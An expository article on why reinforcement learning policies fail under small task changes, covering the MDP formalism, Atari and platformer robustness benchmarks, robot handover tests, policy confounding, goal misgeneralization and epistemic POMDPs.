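# Brittleness of reinforcement learning policies to task variation

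## Policies, tasks and what counts as a variation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested a program trained by reinforcement learning to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. The program typically scored 391 points, but it scored 4 when the researchers coloured the paddle and the ball red.

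In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The method has produced strong players of video games and working controllers for walking robots. However, the programs it produces tend to be brittle, meaning that they do very well in their training conditions and badly after a change that a person would easily handle. To measure that brittleness, or to argue about how to reduce it, we have to say exactly what changed and what stayed the same. The terms for describing this are defined using a small amount of mathematics.

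### The decision process

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. The standard model of both is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (full descriptions of the situation at one moment), a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. The transition rule, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state.

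A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action. In current practice it is usually a neural network, with sensor readings or screen images going in and an action coming out. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* of a policy in an environment M is the total reward it can expect to collect in an episode:

$$R_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

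Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. With γ at 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

The *optimal policy* for M is the one with the highest return in M. This definition does not constrain what the policy does in other environments.

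Often the agent gets only an *observation* of the state. The Breakout program received the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to grey. The red paddle therefore appeared to it only as a different shade of grey, but that change was enough to make it fail. *History-dependent* policies also take in past observations and actions, which lets them infer facts that no single observation contains.

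### Families of environments and kinds of change

Researchers describe a task that varies as a family of MDPs rather than a single one. Each MDP is labelled by a *context*, such as a friction coefficient, a colour scheme or the layout of a maze. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines the context as fixed within an episode and as determining everything about the environment except the set of available actions. Its usual example is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, where the context is the level number. Researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels and test it on the full range. If the policy was designed for an unmodified member of the family, that member is called the *nominal environment*.

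Treating the context as fixed is a simplification. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) distinguishes contexts that the surroundings impose, such as gravity or lighting, from those that arise from the agent's own activity or condition, such as a draining battery, worn joints or a failed limb. The second kind can change during an episode.

Kirk and colleagues sort variations into changes of observation, dynamics, reward and starting state. Robotics adds a fifth, the body.

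A change of observation alters only what the agent sees. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, give the example of a gamer who masters a racing game and can keep playing it right after a graphics upgrade, because the rules and controls are the same. They also built a policy that such a change cannot affect, since its only inputs are its past actions and the rewards that followed. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, this policy scored 759 in the original colours and 755 after the colours were changed. However, it reached only 66% of the score of a policy that could observe the state, and the approach needs an informative reward at nearly every step.

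A change of dynamics alters the effects of actions. The usual examples are changes in friction, mass and motor strength, but changes in an opponent's behaviour also count, because the opponent is part of the environment. In one variant of Pong by Blüml and colleagues, the opponent's paddle freezes after returning the ball, which ought to make the game easier. A program that had won the original game by 18 points lost this variant by 15. Some catalogues, such as the benchmark suite *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), list disturbed actions separately, for example when a motor executes something other than the command, but these can be treated mathematically as changes of dynamics.

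The reward changes when the goal changes, such as when a self-driving car gets a new destination. The policy then usually needs some indication of the new goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well on every task in the family. The starting state changes when a robot begins in an unfamiliar pose. Most layout changes are also changes of starting state, since the walls of a maze are part of the state in which the episode begins.

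Changes to a robot's body are harder to classify. A heavier leg changes only the dynamics, but an extra leg also changes the number of motors to command and joints to read. A network built for the old body may then not accept the new inputs, and the definition of a family with fixed actions no longer applies. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes learned walking policies as typically tied to one robot, and says they need more engineering whenever the legs, motors or mechanical properties change. Sharing one policy among several bodies helps, but unevenly. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) trained a single policy to get small humanoid robots back on their feet after a fall, leaving one robot out of each training run. The policy succeeded in 72% of attempts on one left-out robot and in 17–42% on the other six.

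There is more evidence about some of these kinds of change than others. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued in 2021, 76% varied the starting state, 53% the observation, 36% the reward and 35% the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone. The imbalance exists because repainting or rearranging a simulated scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

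The size of the loss depends a good deal on the kind of change, and not only in robots and games. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar classification to language models that call software tools, testing 21 models, most of them with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Typos and paraphrases, which are changes of observation, cut accuracy by less than 5%. Tool failures, such as a timeout on the first call, are changes of dynamics and cut it by about 30%. Misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed cut it by about 40%. Zhou and colleagues classify these as changes of reward because a deployed system may score tool choices on cost and speed. However, the model receives the descriptions as text, so a stricter classification would count them as changes of observation, and the finding that such changes are nearly harmless would no longer hold.

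### Measuring what a change costs

A test can stay inside the range of contexts used in training (*interpolation*) or go outside it (*extrapolation*). Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) provide a numerical example in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, where they multiplied the mass of simulated bodies by some factor. A test at a factor of 1.25 is extrapolation if training covers factors from 0.85 to 1.15, but interpolation if training covers 0.70 to 1.30. The label describes the test's relation to the training range, not the difficulty of the test itself.

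Training on a range of variations that includes the test conditions does not guarantee better performance. Hamed and colleagues found that policies trained on ranges wide enough to cover the test conditions did not consistently beat policies trained on narrower ranges that missed them. On a task of spinning an object with a simulated finger, policies trained on the narrow range did well in tests entirely outside it. Wider ranges make the learning problem harder and give the agent less experience with each variation.

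When tasks vary in several factors, there is an intermediate case in which the policy is tested on a new combination of values that each appeared in training. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. For example, the training might include heavy robots and icy floors, but never a heavy robot on an icy floor.

Tests also differ in how much the agent may learn before it is scored. In a *zero-shot* test, the policy enters the new environment with no further training and no data from it. A history-dependent policy may still adjust within an episode, using only what it learns in that episode. In a *few-shot* test, the agent first gets a small budget of trials. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets this budget at k episodes, after which the agent must commit to one policy for evaluation. *H-Zero* (2025) uses "few-shot" more loosely, for a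 walking policy that transfers to a new humanoid robot after a shortened period of training. Few-shot and zero-shot scores are therefore not comparable, even on the same variation. The zero-shot standard is stricter, and Kirk and colleagues defend it on safety grounds. A robot that needs to fall several times before it adapts may be unacceptable, and in high-stakes uses every policy update may mean repeating an expensive audit.

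The usual summary number is the *generalisation gap*, the return in the training environments minus the return in the test environments:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

For the Breakout program, with one training and one test environment, the gap is 391 − 4 = 387. A bad policy can have a small gap. One that acts at random, for example, scores equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. A policy that earns 10 in training and 4 in the test is better in both than one that earns 3 in each, but its gap is 6 while the other's is zero. The gap can also mislead if the test environments are easier than the training ones or give rewards on a different scale. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, for breaking ties or where people need assurance that performance after deployment will stay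 close to what they saw in training.

### A forest with three routes

Kumar and colleagues illustrate brittleness with a walk through a forest that has several paths. A learning algorithm may memorise only the shortest path, whereas a person who has wandered about the forest remembers the others too. The example is small enough to work through by hand once numbers are added.

An agent starts at a fork at the edge of a forest and has to reach the far side. It receives a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for each step. Rewards are not discounted, so the return of a successful crossing is 20 minus the number of steps.

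| Route | Steps | Return when open | Can it be blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Yes, halfway |
| B | 11 | 9 | Yes, halfway |
| C | 14 | 6 | No |

In the nominal forest, all three routes are open and the optimal policy takes A. In a varied forest, a fallen tree blocks A or B. The agent cannot see the tree from the fork, so it discovers the tree only after walking 5 steps and must then walk 5 steps back before trying another route. These steps count the same as any others. The tree stays in place between episodes, so in a few-shot test the agent can use what it learns from a failed attempt in later episodes.

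In the sorting above, the fallen tree is a change of dynamics because the places and possible moves are the same, but one move now leaves the agent where it is. The example is hard because the change is hidden. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a fair benchmark should allow one policy to be optimal in every training and test version of the task. New wall textures in a video game meet this condition because the best move stays the same. Hidden changes of gravity or friction often break it. If a simulated robot's policy receives only the positions and speeds of its joints at one instant, that input doesn't show whether gravity is strong or weak, though the best action depends on it.

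The forest also breaks the condition. The best first move is towards A if A is open, and towards B if a tree blocks A and B is clear, but the two forests look identical from the fork. Giving the policy a memory is a common fix for hidden changes, but it can't improve the first move here because the agent discovers the tree only after taking the 5 steps. No policy can therefore get the best possible return in every version. The policy with the best average return across versions may also differ from the one with the best worst-case return.

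Researchers disagree about whether a variation must be present in training for the agent to handle it later. For an agent crossing a forest, the question is whether it has to meet a fallen tree in training, or whether it is enough to have learned routes B and C while route A was still open. Many researchers think the variation must be present. They use domain randomisation, which sets the parameters of the training environment at random so that real conditions are less likely to fall outside what the policy has met. Kumar and colleagues disagree, pointing out that altering the training environment is sometimes impossible, and that even when it is possible, people may not know which changes to make without sacrificing performance. Their method, SMERL, learns several good solutions in a single unaltered environment and picks among them later. Other researchers rely on the agent adapting after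 deployment.

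## How far scores fall when a familiar task changes slightly

Programs trained on an Atari game lose much of their score under most small changes to it, including changes that make the game easier for a person. For the newest study, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that they could alter any part of them. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies on 15 of the unaltered games, then tested the policies on altered versions without further training. Scores fell under most of the changes and rarely rose. In several games, the policy failed when only the pictures of the objects changed.

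*JAXtari* extends the 2025 study that produced the Breakout and Pong results, and some researchers worked on both. The earlier study gives fuller numbers, and its researchers also tested people.

### Atari games made easier

Blüml and colleagues changed the Atari games by overwriting values in the console's working memory during play, because the games' code is proprietary and they could not edit the rules directly. To freeze the opponent in Pong, for example, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball was travelling towards the trained player, they replaced the opponent's vertical position with its previous one, so the opponent stood still. Their collection of edits, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

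Most of the edits remove a difficulty. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and a collision sends it back. One edit stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts, and one edit removes both dangers. In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice. One edit lines up the blocks and holds them still. Other edits barely change the game. In Space Invaders, the researchers moved the protective shields one or three pixels to the right, a change that people often fail to notice.

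The study tested five algorithms that learn from the screen image. Three of them, DQN, C51 and i-DQN, estimate how much reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Each policy trained on 200 million frames of a single game, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. During training, the game repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one a quarter of the time, so a policy could not succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of button presses.

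Some edits also change how many points are on offer, so the researchers compared each score with that of a player who presses buttons at random:

$$\text{change} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{original}}}{|L_{\text{original}}|}$$

L is the policy's score minus the random player's score in the same version of the game. A change of 0 means the policy did as well as before, and −1 means it did no better than random play. The fall from 391 to 4 in Breakout is a change of about −0.99.

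Across 32 variations of 17 games, all five algorithms lost a significant part of their scores. IMPALA held up best, and its average on the altered games was still above that of expert human players. It nevertheless lost more than half of its score on 10 of 15 games, which is possible because a policy that starts far above human level can lose half its score and still be ahead. Blüml and colleagues conclude that network design matters more than the choice of algorithm. The evidence for this from the screen-based policies is weak, since IMPALA was the only one with a different network and it also used a different algorithm.

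### The same changes, played by people

To check that the altered games were easier, the researchers recruited players through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 128, aged 18 to 73. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a scored 15 minutes, and then played one variation of it for another 15. Human scores rose clearly on 11 of the 15 games and fell on Ms Pac-Man.

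The design favours the human players in two ways. Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may be practice. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much. People also kept learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the trained policies were fixed, so the human test was closer to few-shot than to zero-shot. Practice could explain a modest rise, but it seems unlikely to have hidden a collapse like the one in Breakout. The samples were also small, with eight or nine people per game.

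An earlier round of tests had similar results. In *HackAtari* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, PPO's scores dropped on every variation tested, while human scores rose on all but Boxing. New policies trained directly on altered games mastered the changes, so the edits had not made the games unplayable for a program.

### What a drop on an easier task shows

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on shortcuts, cues that happen to work in the original game but have little to do with the skill it is supposed to require. A drop in score on a harder version would be weak evidence for this, because a policy could have learned the right skills and still lack the extra ones the harder version needs. People would do worse too. A drop on an easier version can't be explained this way. If a policy had learned to cross Freeway by avoiding cars, it should cross at least as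 well when the cars are parked.

But "easier" here means easier for people, who already know that a parked car is safe to walk past and that a red ball is still a ball. The policy has seen only one game. In its version of Breakout, the ball always had the same shape, shade and motion, so the policy couldn't have learned which of these mattered. The comparison is between a policy with 39 days of experience in one game and a person with half an hour in that game plus a lifetime of other experience. It is a correct guide to where the policy will fail and a person won't, but it doesn't show that the learning algorithm generalizes worse than a person would from the same experience.

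A drop in score also doesn't identify which cue the policy relied on. A network that has never received an image of Freeway with every car stopped may respond to one with more or less arbitrary actions. That failure could result from the unfamiliar input alone, without any particular shortcut. The Pong edit is more informative because it changes only the opponent's movement, which ties the drop to the opponent.

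Some edits take away the points the policy had learned to collect. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys as well as by climbing to the joey, and a policy can settle for punching monkeys on the bottom floor. Without monkeys, that policy has no other way to score because it never learned to climb. This is a real weakness, but the policy did not misread the screen. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They recommend reporting visual changes, changes of dynamics, changes of reward and simplifications separately. Their concern is close to Irpan and Song's condition for a fair benchmark, that one policy can be optimal in every version.

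The colour changes and the shifted shields are the strongest evidence that policies rely on shortcuts. They barely change the best way to play, so a policy that had learned what the objects do should play much as before.

### Policies that receive objects instead of pixels

If the problem lies in how policies process the screen image, giving them information about the objects in it should help. Blüml and colleagues tested several policies that use such information. One, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), receives the screen with everything but the relevant objects blanked out. Another feeds information about the objects into an ordinary neural network. A third, SCoBots, uses readable rules about objects and the relations between them, such as how far the ball is above the paddle.

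SCoBots had the smallest overall loss of any method in the study, at 20%. Object-based policies coped much better with changes of colour, but their advantage was far smaller when the logic of the game changed. This is roughly what one would expect, because a list of positions contains no colours, so repainting the ball cannot affect the policy as long as the software still finds the ball. If the opponent in Pong freezes, however, its listed position differs from anything in training, and a rule that depended on it still fails. In a conference poster on the blanked-out screens, Blüml, Dillies and colleagues also report that the policies resisted visual distractions but remained vulnerable to changed game mechanics.

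Blüml and colleagues argue from these results that policies need human-like built-in assumptions, such as that the world consists of objects that act on each other. The colour results support this, but the results on game logic show that knowing about objects is not enough, and they leave open which further assumptions would be enough. A practical drawback is that someone has to supply a way of finding the objects in each new game. The study also trained each policy on one unaltered game, so it doesn't show whether more varied experience would have worked as well as the built-in assumptions.

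### One visual factor at a time

Memory edits often change several things at once. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a custom-built game, a simple platformer in which a character runs right and jumps over obstacles. Each test changes one visual setting and leaves the physics and rewards unchanged.

A little algebra shows why this isolates the cause. Write s for the true situation in the game, o for the picture on the screen, and O_ξ(o | s) for the probability that the visual settings ξ produce that picture in that situation. A policy π that reacts only to the current picture then behaves in situation s as follows:

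$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_{o} \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

The visual settings affect only O_ξ. Changing them may make the policy act differently in the same situation, but each action still has the same consequences. Any loss of return must therefore come from how the policy responds to the new picture, not from a harder task.

The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings. Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO ten times on each pair. They counted an episode as a success if the character covered nearly the whole course.

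| What changed | Success in training version | Success in altered version | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout colour | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distracting figures | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
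| The character's own appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

The last column shows that most policies kept the character running. Under the image filters, the character covered 88% of its usual distance but reached the end in only 11% of episodes. Measured by distance alone, the loss would have looked mild.

A policy that always holds down "right" and "jump" finishes the course 59% of the time. Its return is very low because each jump is penalized, but it uses no visual input, so filters can't affect it. Under altered lighting or filters, the trained policies finished far less often than this one.

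Within each factor, individual results differed widely from the average. Policies trained on a plain black background lost 92% of their success when it turned purple and 99% when it turned to random noise. Those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on three colours they had never seen. Policies trained on one photograph lost 10% when tested on another, and those trained on three photographs lost none. At least for backgrounds, then, what the policy saw in training mattered more than whether the test background was new.

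The table's ranking of factors may not hold generally. After a trial run, the researchers chose the 34 pairs to include both mild and severe failures. The layout row rests on a single pair, in which cyan became red. The scores are generous because they record each policy's best result at any point in training, and finding that point requires testing on the altered version. *KAGE-Bench* also doesn't compare the policies with people, who might well struggle with heavy noise but would not struggle with a purple background.

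### Sensors, roads and robot arms

Losses of similar size occur in simulated robots and cars. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, regrouped the published results of two benchmarks by what had changed. In one of them, *Robust Gymnasium*, a policy trained with PPO to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, scored 5,751 in normal conditions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced the score to 901 when added to the sensor readings, but only to 3,790 when added to the motor commands. Noise of the same numerical size may not be equally severe in both places, so this does not prove that sensor faults are worse in general.

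The other benchmark, RL-ViGen, tested policies that learn from camera images. Replacing a simulated robot arm with two other models reduced returns by roughly 75–84% for all seven methods tested, even though the new arms accepted the same commands. In a driving simulator, a policy trained with a method called SVEA scored about 90 in its training conditions and 98 under a mild change of weather and lighting. A severe change reduced its score to 22 and unfamiliar road layouts reduced it to 3.3, drops that the mild test alone would not have revealed.

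No method in these comparisons was the most robust to every change. The percentages for RL-ViGen are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to read the training scores off published graphs.

### The first measurements

These failures were already known before HackAtari. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on a game's default mode and found that the policy transferred poorly to the alternative modes Atari's designers had built into the game. Standard techniques against overfitting (fitting the training data too closely) improved the transfer. Blüml and colleagues turned to simpler versions of the games because, they point out, such tests had used more complex ones.

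In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a policy on Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly higher up the screen. The policy performed badly after this change.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained policies on sets of mazes and tested them on new mazes of the same kind. Policies that all earned the best possible reward in training could score very differently on the new mazes, so it was impossible to tell from training scores which ones had learned to find their way. Adding randomness to the training, a common precaution at the time, did not reliably prevent or reveal the overfitting.

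## Why training in one environment produces a fragile policy

A training score measures only how well a policy did in the situations it met during training, so the maze policies of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues looked equally good until the researchers tested them on new mazes.

### Reward leaves much of the policy undecided

A policy's return depends only on its actions in the states it reaches. Two policies that agree in those states therefore have the same return, however much they differ in other states.

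In the nominal forest, every policy that walks straight down route A has a return of 10. Suppose one such policy would turn back and take route B if a step forward failed to move it, while another would keep trying to step forward. No tree has fallen in the nominal forest, so the two policies act identically there and training cannot favour either. When a tree does block A, the policy that turns back crosses in 21 steps, for a return of −1. The other policy stays at the tree and loses a point per step until the episode ends.

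The structure of the network, the learning algorithm and the random starting weights, rather than reward, therefore determine which policy training produces. More training of the same kind does not help. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent with unlimited data and computation would still learn only how to solve its training task. If the test task is too different, no learning algorithm can make up for what the agent did not learn. For example, learning long division may teach an agent nothing useful for navigation.

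Training in more environments rules out more policies, but a flawed policy can survive if the environments that expose it are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a policy that always heads for the corner earns almost as much as one that heads for the cheese. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two policies head for different places, and suppose that training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible return, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, a corner-seeking policy can meet this stopping criterion.

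For example, if the cheese lies outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, a policy that ignores it loses at most 0.01 in average return. If the cheese lies outside the corner in 90% of mazes after deployment, and missing it lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time, the same policy falls more than 0.45 short of the best average return. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, α is zero, and even perfect optimisation does not resolve the ambiguity.

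The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass, because it doesn't account for the inductive biases of the network and algorithm. In the accompanying experiments, however, policies trained on randomly drawn grid worlds did pursue the wrong goal.

### Any cue that works in training will do

The opponent's paddle in Pong moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Its height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and a policy can play well by following the opponent's paddle.

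*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) raised this possibility after comparing two hand-written opponents. Policies trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball became much stronger than those whose opponent tracked it only part of the time. The paper suggests that the opponent's paddle served as an extra sign of where the ball was. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which introduced SCoBots. Because a SCoBot's policy is a decision tree over readable quantities, the researchers could follow individual decisions. The Pong tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which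 may make the paddle a more reliable signal.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary screen-based policies fell to the level of random play. When the opponent was removed from the SCoBots' inputs, the resulting policies could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. The ball's position had been enough to play well, but the reward did not favour relying on it over the paddle's position.

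Hiding the paddle also changes the image that screen-based policies receive, so for them Blüml and colleagues' test with a frozen but visible opponent is better evidence. Inspecting these networks would not have exposed the problem, because maps of which pixels influenced their decisions highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a policy that relied on the right features.

The misleading cue in Pong comes from the way the game was programmed, but a policy can also create such cues itself. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then walk to the goal of the same colour. It sees the signal only once, so early in training it has to remember the colour. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location reveals the colour, and the network can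 drop the memory without doing worse.

The researchers then added a patch of ice that slides the agent from one path to the other. Policies trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal. Under the agent's usual policy, reaching the green goal always earns +1. If something else puts the agent there, the reward is +1 or −1, depending on a signal the policy no longer uses. Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding* and proved that it occurs whenever a policy's habits let the network use fewer variables than the task requires in general. The agent could have walked the same unusual paths in the original maze, so the failure does not require anything new in the test.

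The timing of the decline supports this account. PPO's returns in the icy maze rose at first and fell only once the policy consistently followed particular paths. DQN did not have this problem, because it also learns from stored experience gathered by earlier versions of its policy. When the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN's test returns fell too. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones protected PPO in this maze, but random noise was not enough in a similar task where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. These are tiny environments built to show the effect, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong it is in realistic ones.

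Many learning algorithms use the *advantage* of an action, which may offer some protection. The advantage is the action's estimated return minus the average return in situations that the network treats as the same. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, proved that it contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is how often that state and action occur among the cases the network groups together. A combination that makes up 95% of the cases gets a factor of 0.05, and one that makes up 5% gets 0.95, so rare cases, such as being near the door without the key, count for more. In three simple environments, policies trained with advantages coped with unusual paths, while policies trained with plain action values did not.

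However, PPO normally uses advantages too, and it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau found that batch size and how the advantages are scaled make a large difference. The weighting also can't help if a training batch contains no rare cases.

Whether a simpler policy is more fragile depends on what the simplification removes. In policy confounding, the network drops a variable it will later need. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) tests a penalty on policies whose actions depend heavily on the state, using two small grid worlds whose hazards moved every 100 episodes. Larger penalties led to smaller drops in return after each change, but also to lower returns once the agent had adjusted. The penalised policies therefore had lower returns before each change, which left less room for a drop.

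### Small errors lead to unfamiliar states

A policy's mistakes affect what it observes next, whereas an image classifier receives the same next picture even if it mislabels the current one. Training mostly covers the states that the policy reaches when things go well. A push, a slip or a poor action can move the policy slightly outside those states. Its next action is then less reliable and can take it further away, where its actions are even less reliable.

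Rare errors do much more damage when a policy cannot recover from them. Suppose a walking robot has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the states it can handle. If it can always recover within one step, it loses about one step in a 1,000-step episode on average. If it can never recover, it loses about 368 steps on average and has only a 37% chance of completing the episode without a failure.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) measured how well policies cope with states they would not normally reach. One trained policy controlled a simulated robot for part of an episode, and then a different one took over. The handover states came from the first policy's best runs, so that policy was known to do well from them. The researchers trained 160 policies, using four algorithms on four robots. The table gives failure rates for two of the algorithms, and most failures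 were falls. In each case, both policies were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds.

| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, after handover | SAC, own states | SAC, after handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

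Each policy kept its balance by holding the upper body in a different fixed posture, and the states they visited barely overlapped. This is also good evidence that reward does not determine a single policy, since the same algorithm, robot and reward produced policies that could not take over from one another mid-run. The four-legged robot was the exception, probably because it is hard to knock over and can usually recover from a poor action.

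SAC, an algorithm that rewards a policy for acting somewhat randomly, generally did best but still failed often. Policies trained to withstand disturbed sensor readings did not reliably do better. On the humanoid, they failed in 77% of handovers from policies trained the same way.

SAC also learns to estimate future reward, and these estimates gave some indication of when a policy would fail. On the humanoid, they averaged about 590 in states the policy reached by itself. After the policy took over from another SAC policy, they averaged 305 in the states from which it went on to succeed and 103 in those from which it failed.

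If narrow experience causes these failures, broader experience should reduce them. Lan and colleagues tested this by starting some training episodes from states in the agent's own earlier runs. In most settings, this cut SAC's failure rate to less than a third without lowering its normal performance. However, taking over mid-stride from a robot with a different posture is a severe test, so the percentages in the table do not predict how often a robot would fall after an ordinary shove.

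### What the agent has not learned is hidden from it

Training on enough examples to learn the right features, then acting on the best guess, works for ordinary classification. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this approach fails in reinforcement learning, even when the test situations come from the same distribution as the training ones.

Their opening example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. With enough practice in the training zoos, it can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so reading the map is the optimal policy there. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is better in a new zoo. But training never favours the windows, because they are the worse choice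 in every training zoo.

The robot doesn't know how to read this particular map, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it. This is true even though the map gives the location in full, which by the usual definition means nothing is hidden.

#### The epistemic POMDP

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues treat the agent's ignorance as the unseen part of the state, and call the resulting model an *epistemic POMDP*. "Epistemic" means the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, not from chance in the environment.

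The construction begins with a prior, a probability for each environment M that might be the true one. Training supplies evidence D, which rules out some candidates and makes others less likely. The result is a posterior distribution, P(M | D). Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then runs as follows:

1. Draw one environment M from the posterior and keep it fixed for the episode.
2. Let the agent act in M, showing it the ordinary state but not which M was drawn.
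3. Score it by the rewards of M.

The return of a policy in this process is its average over the candidates:

$$R_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[R_M(\pi)\right]$$

If the prior is correct, this equals the policy's expected return at test time. The best policy for generalising is therefore the best policy for a partially observable problem, even if the true environment is fully observable. Such policies generally need memory, because what happens during an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. The best policy without memory is generally stochastic.

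#### Guessing the same label again and again

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem using FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

In a task where an agent guesses a picture's label until it is right or time runs out, the optimal policy for a picture seen in training is to give the correct label immediately. The picture stays the same after a wrong guess, so a policy that depends only on the picture gives the same answer again. On an unfamiliar picture, it either gets the label right on the first guess or repeats the same mistake until time runs out.

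Suppose the agent correctly assigns a new picture a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a coat. If it always guesses "shirt", then in 40% of cases it will never be right. If it guesses "shirt" first and switches to "coat" after an error, it needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses on average.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses, with no limit | Average return, with a limit of 20 |
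|---|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | Unlimited (never succeeds in 40% of cases) | −8.0 |
| Choose at random each time, 50:50 | 2.00 | −1.0 |
| Choose at random each time, about 55:45 | 1.98 | −0.98 |
| Say "shirt", then switch | 1.40 | −0.4 |

The 55:45 split is the best strategy for an agent without memory. Ghosh and colleagues showed that such an agent should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. In ordinary classification the agent gets only one guess, so always saying "shirt" would be best and the difficulty does not arise.

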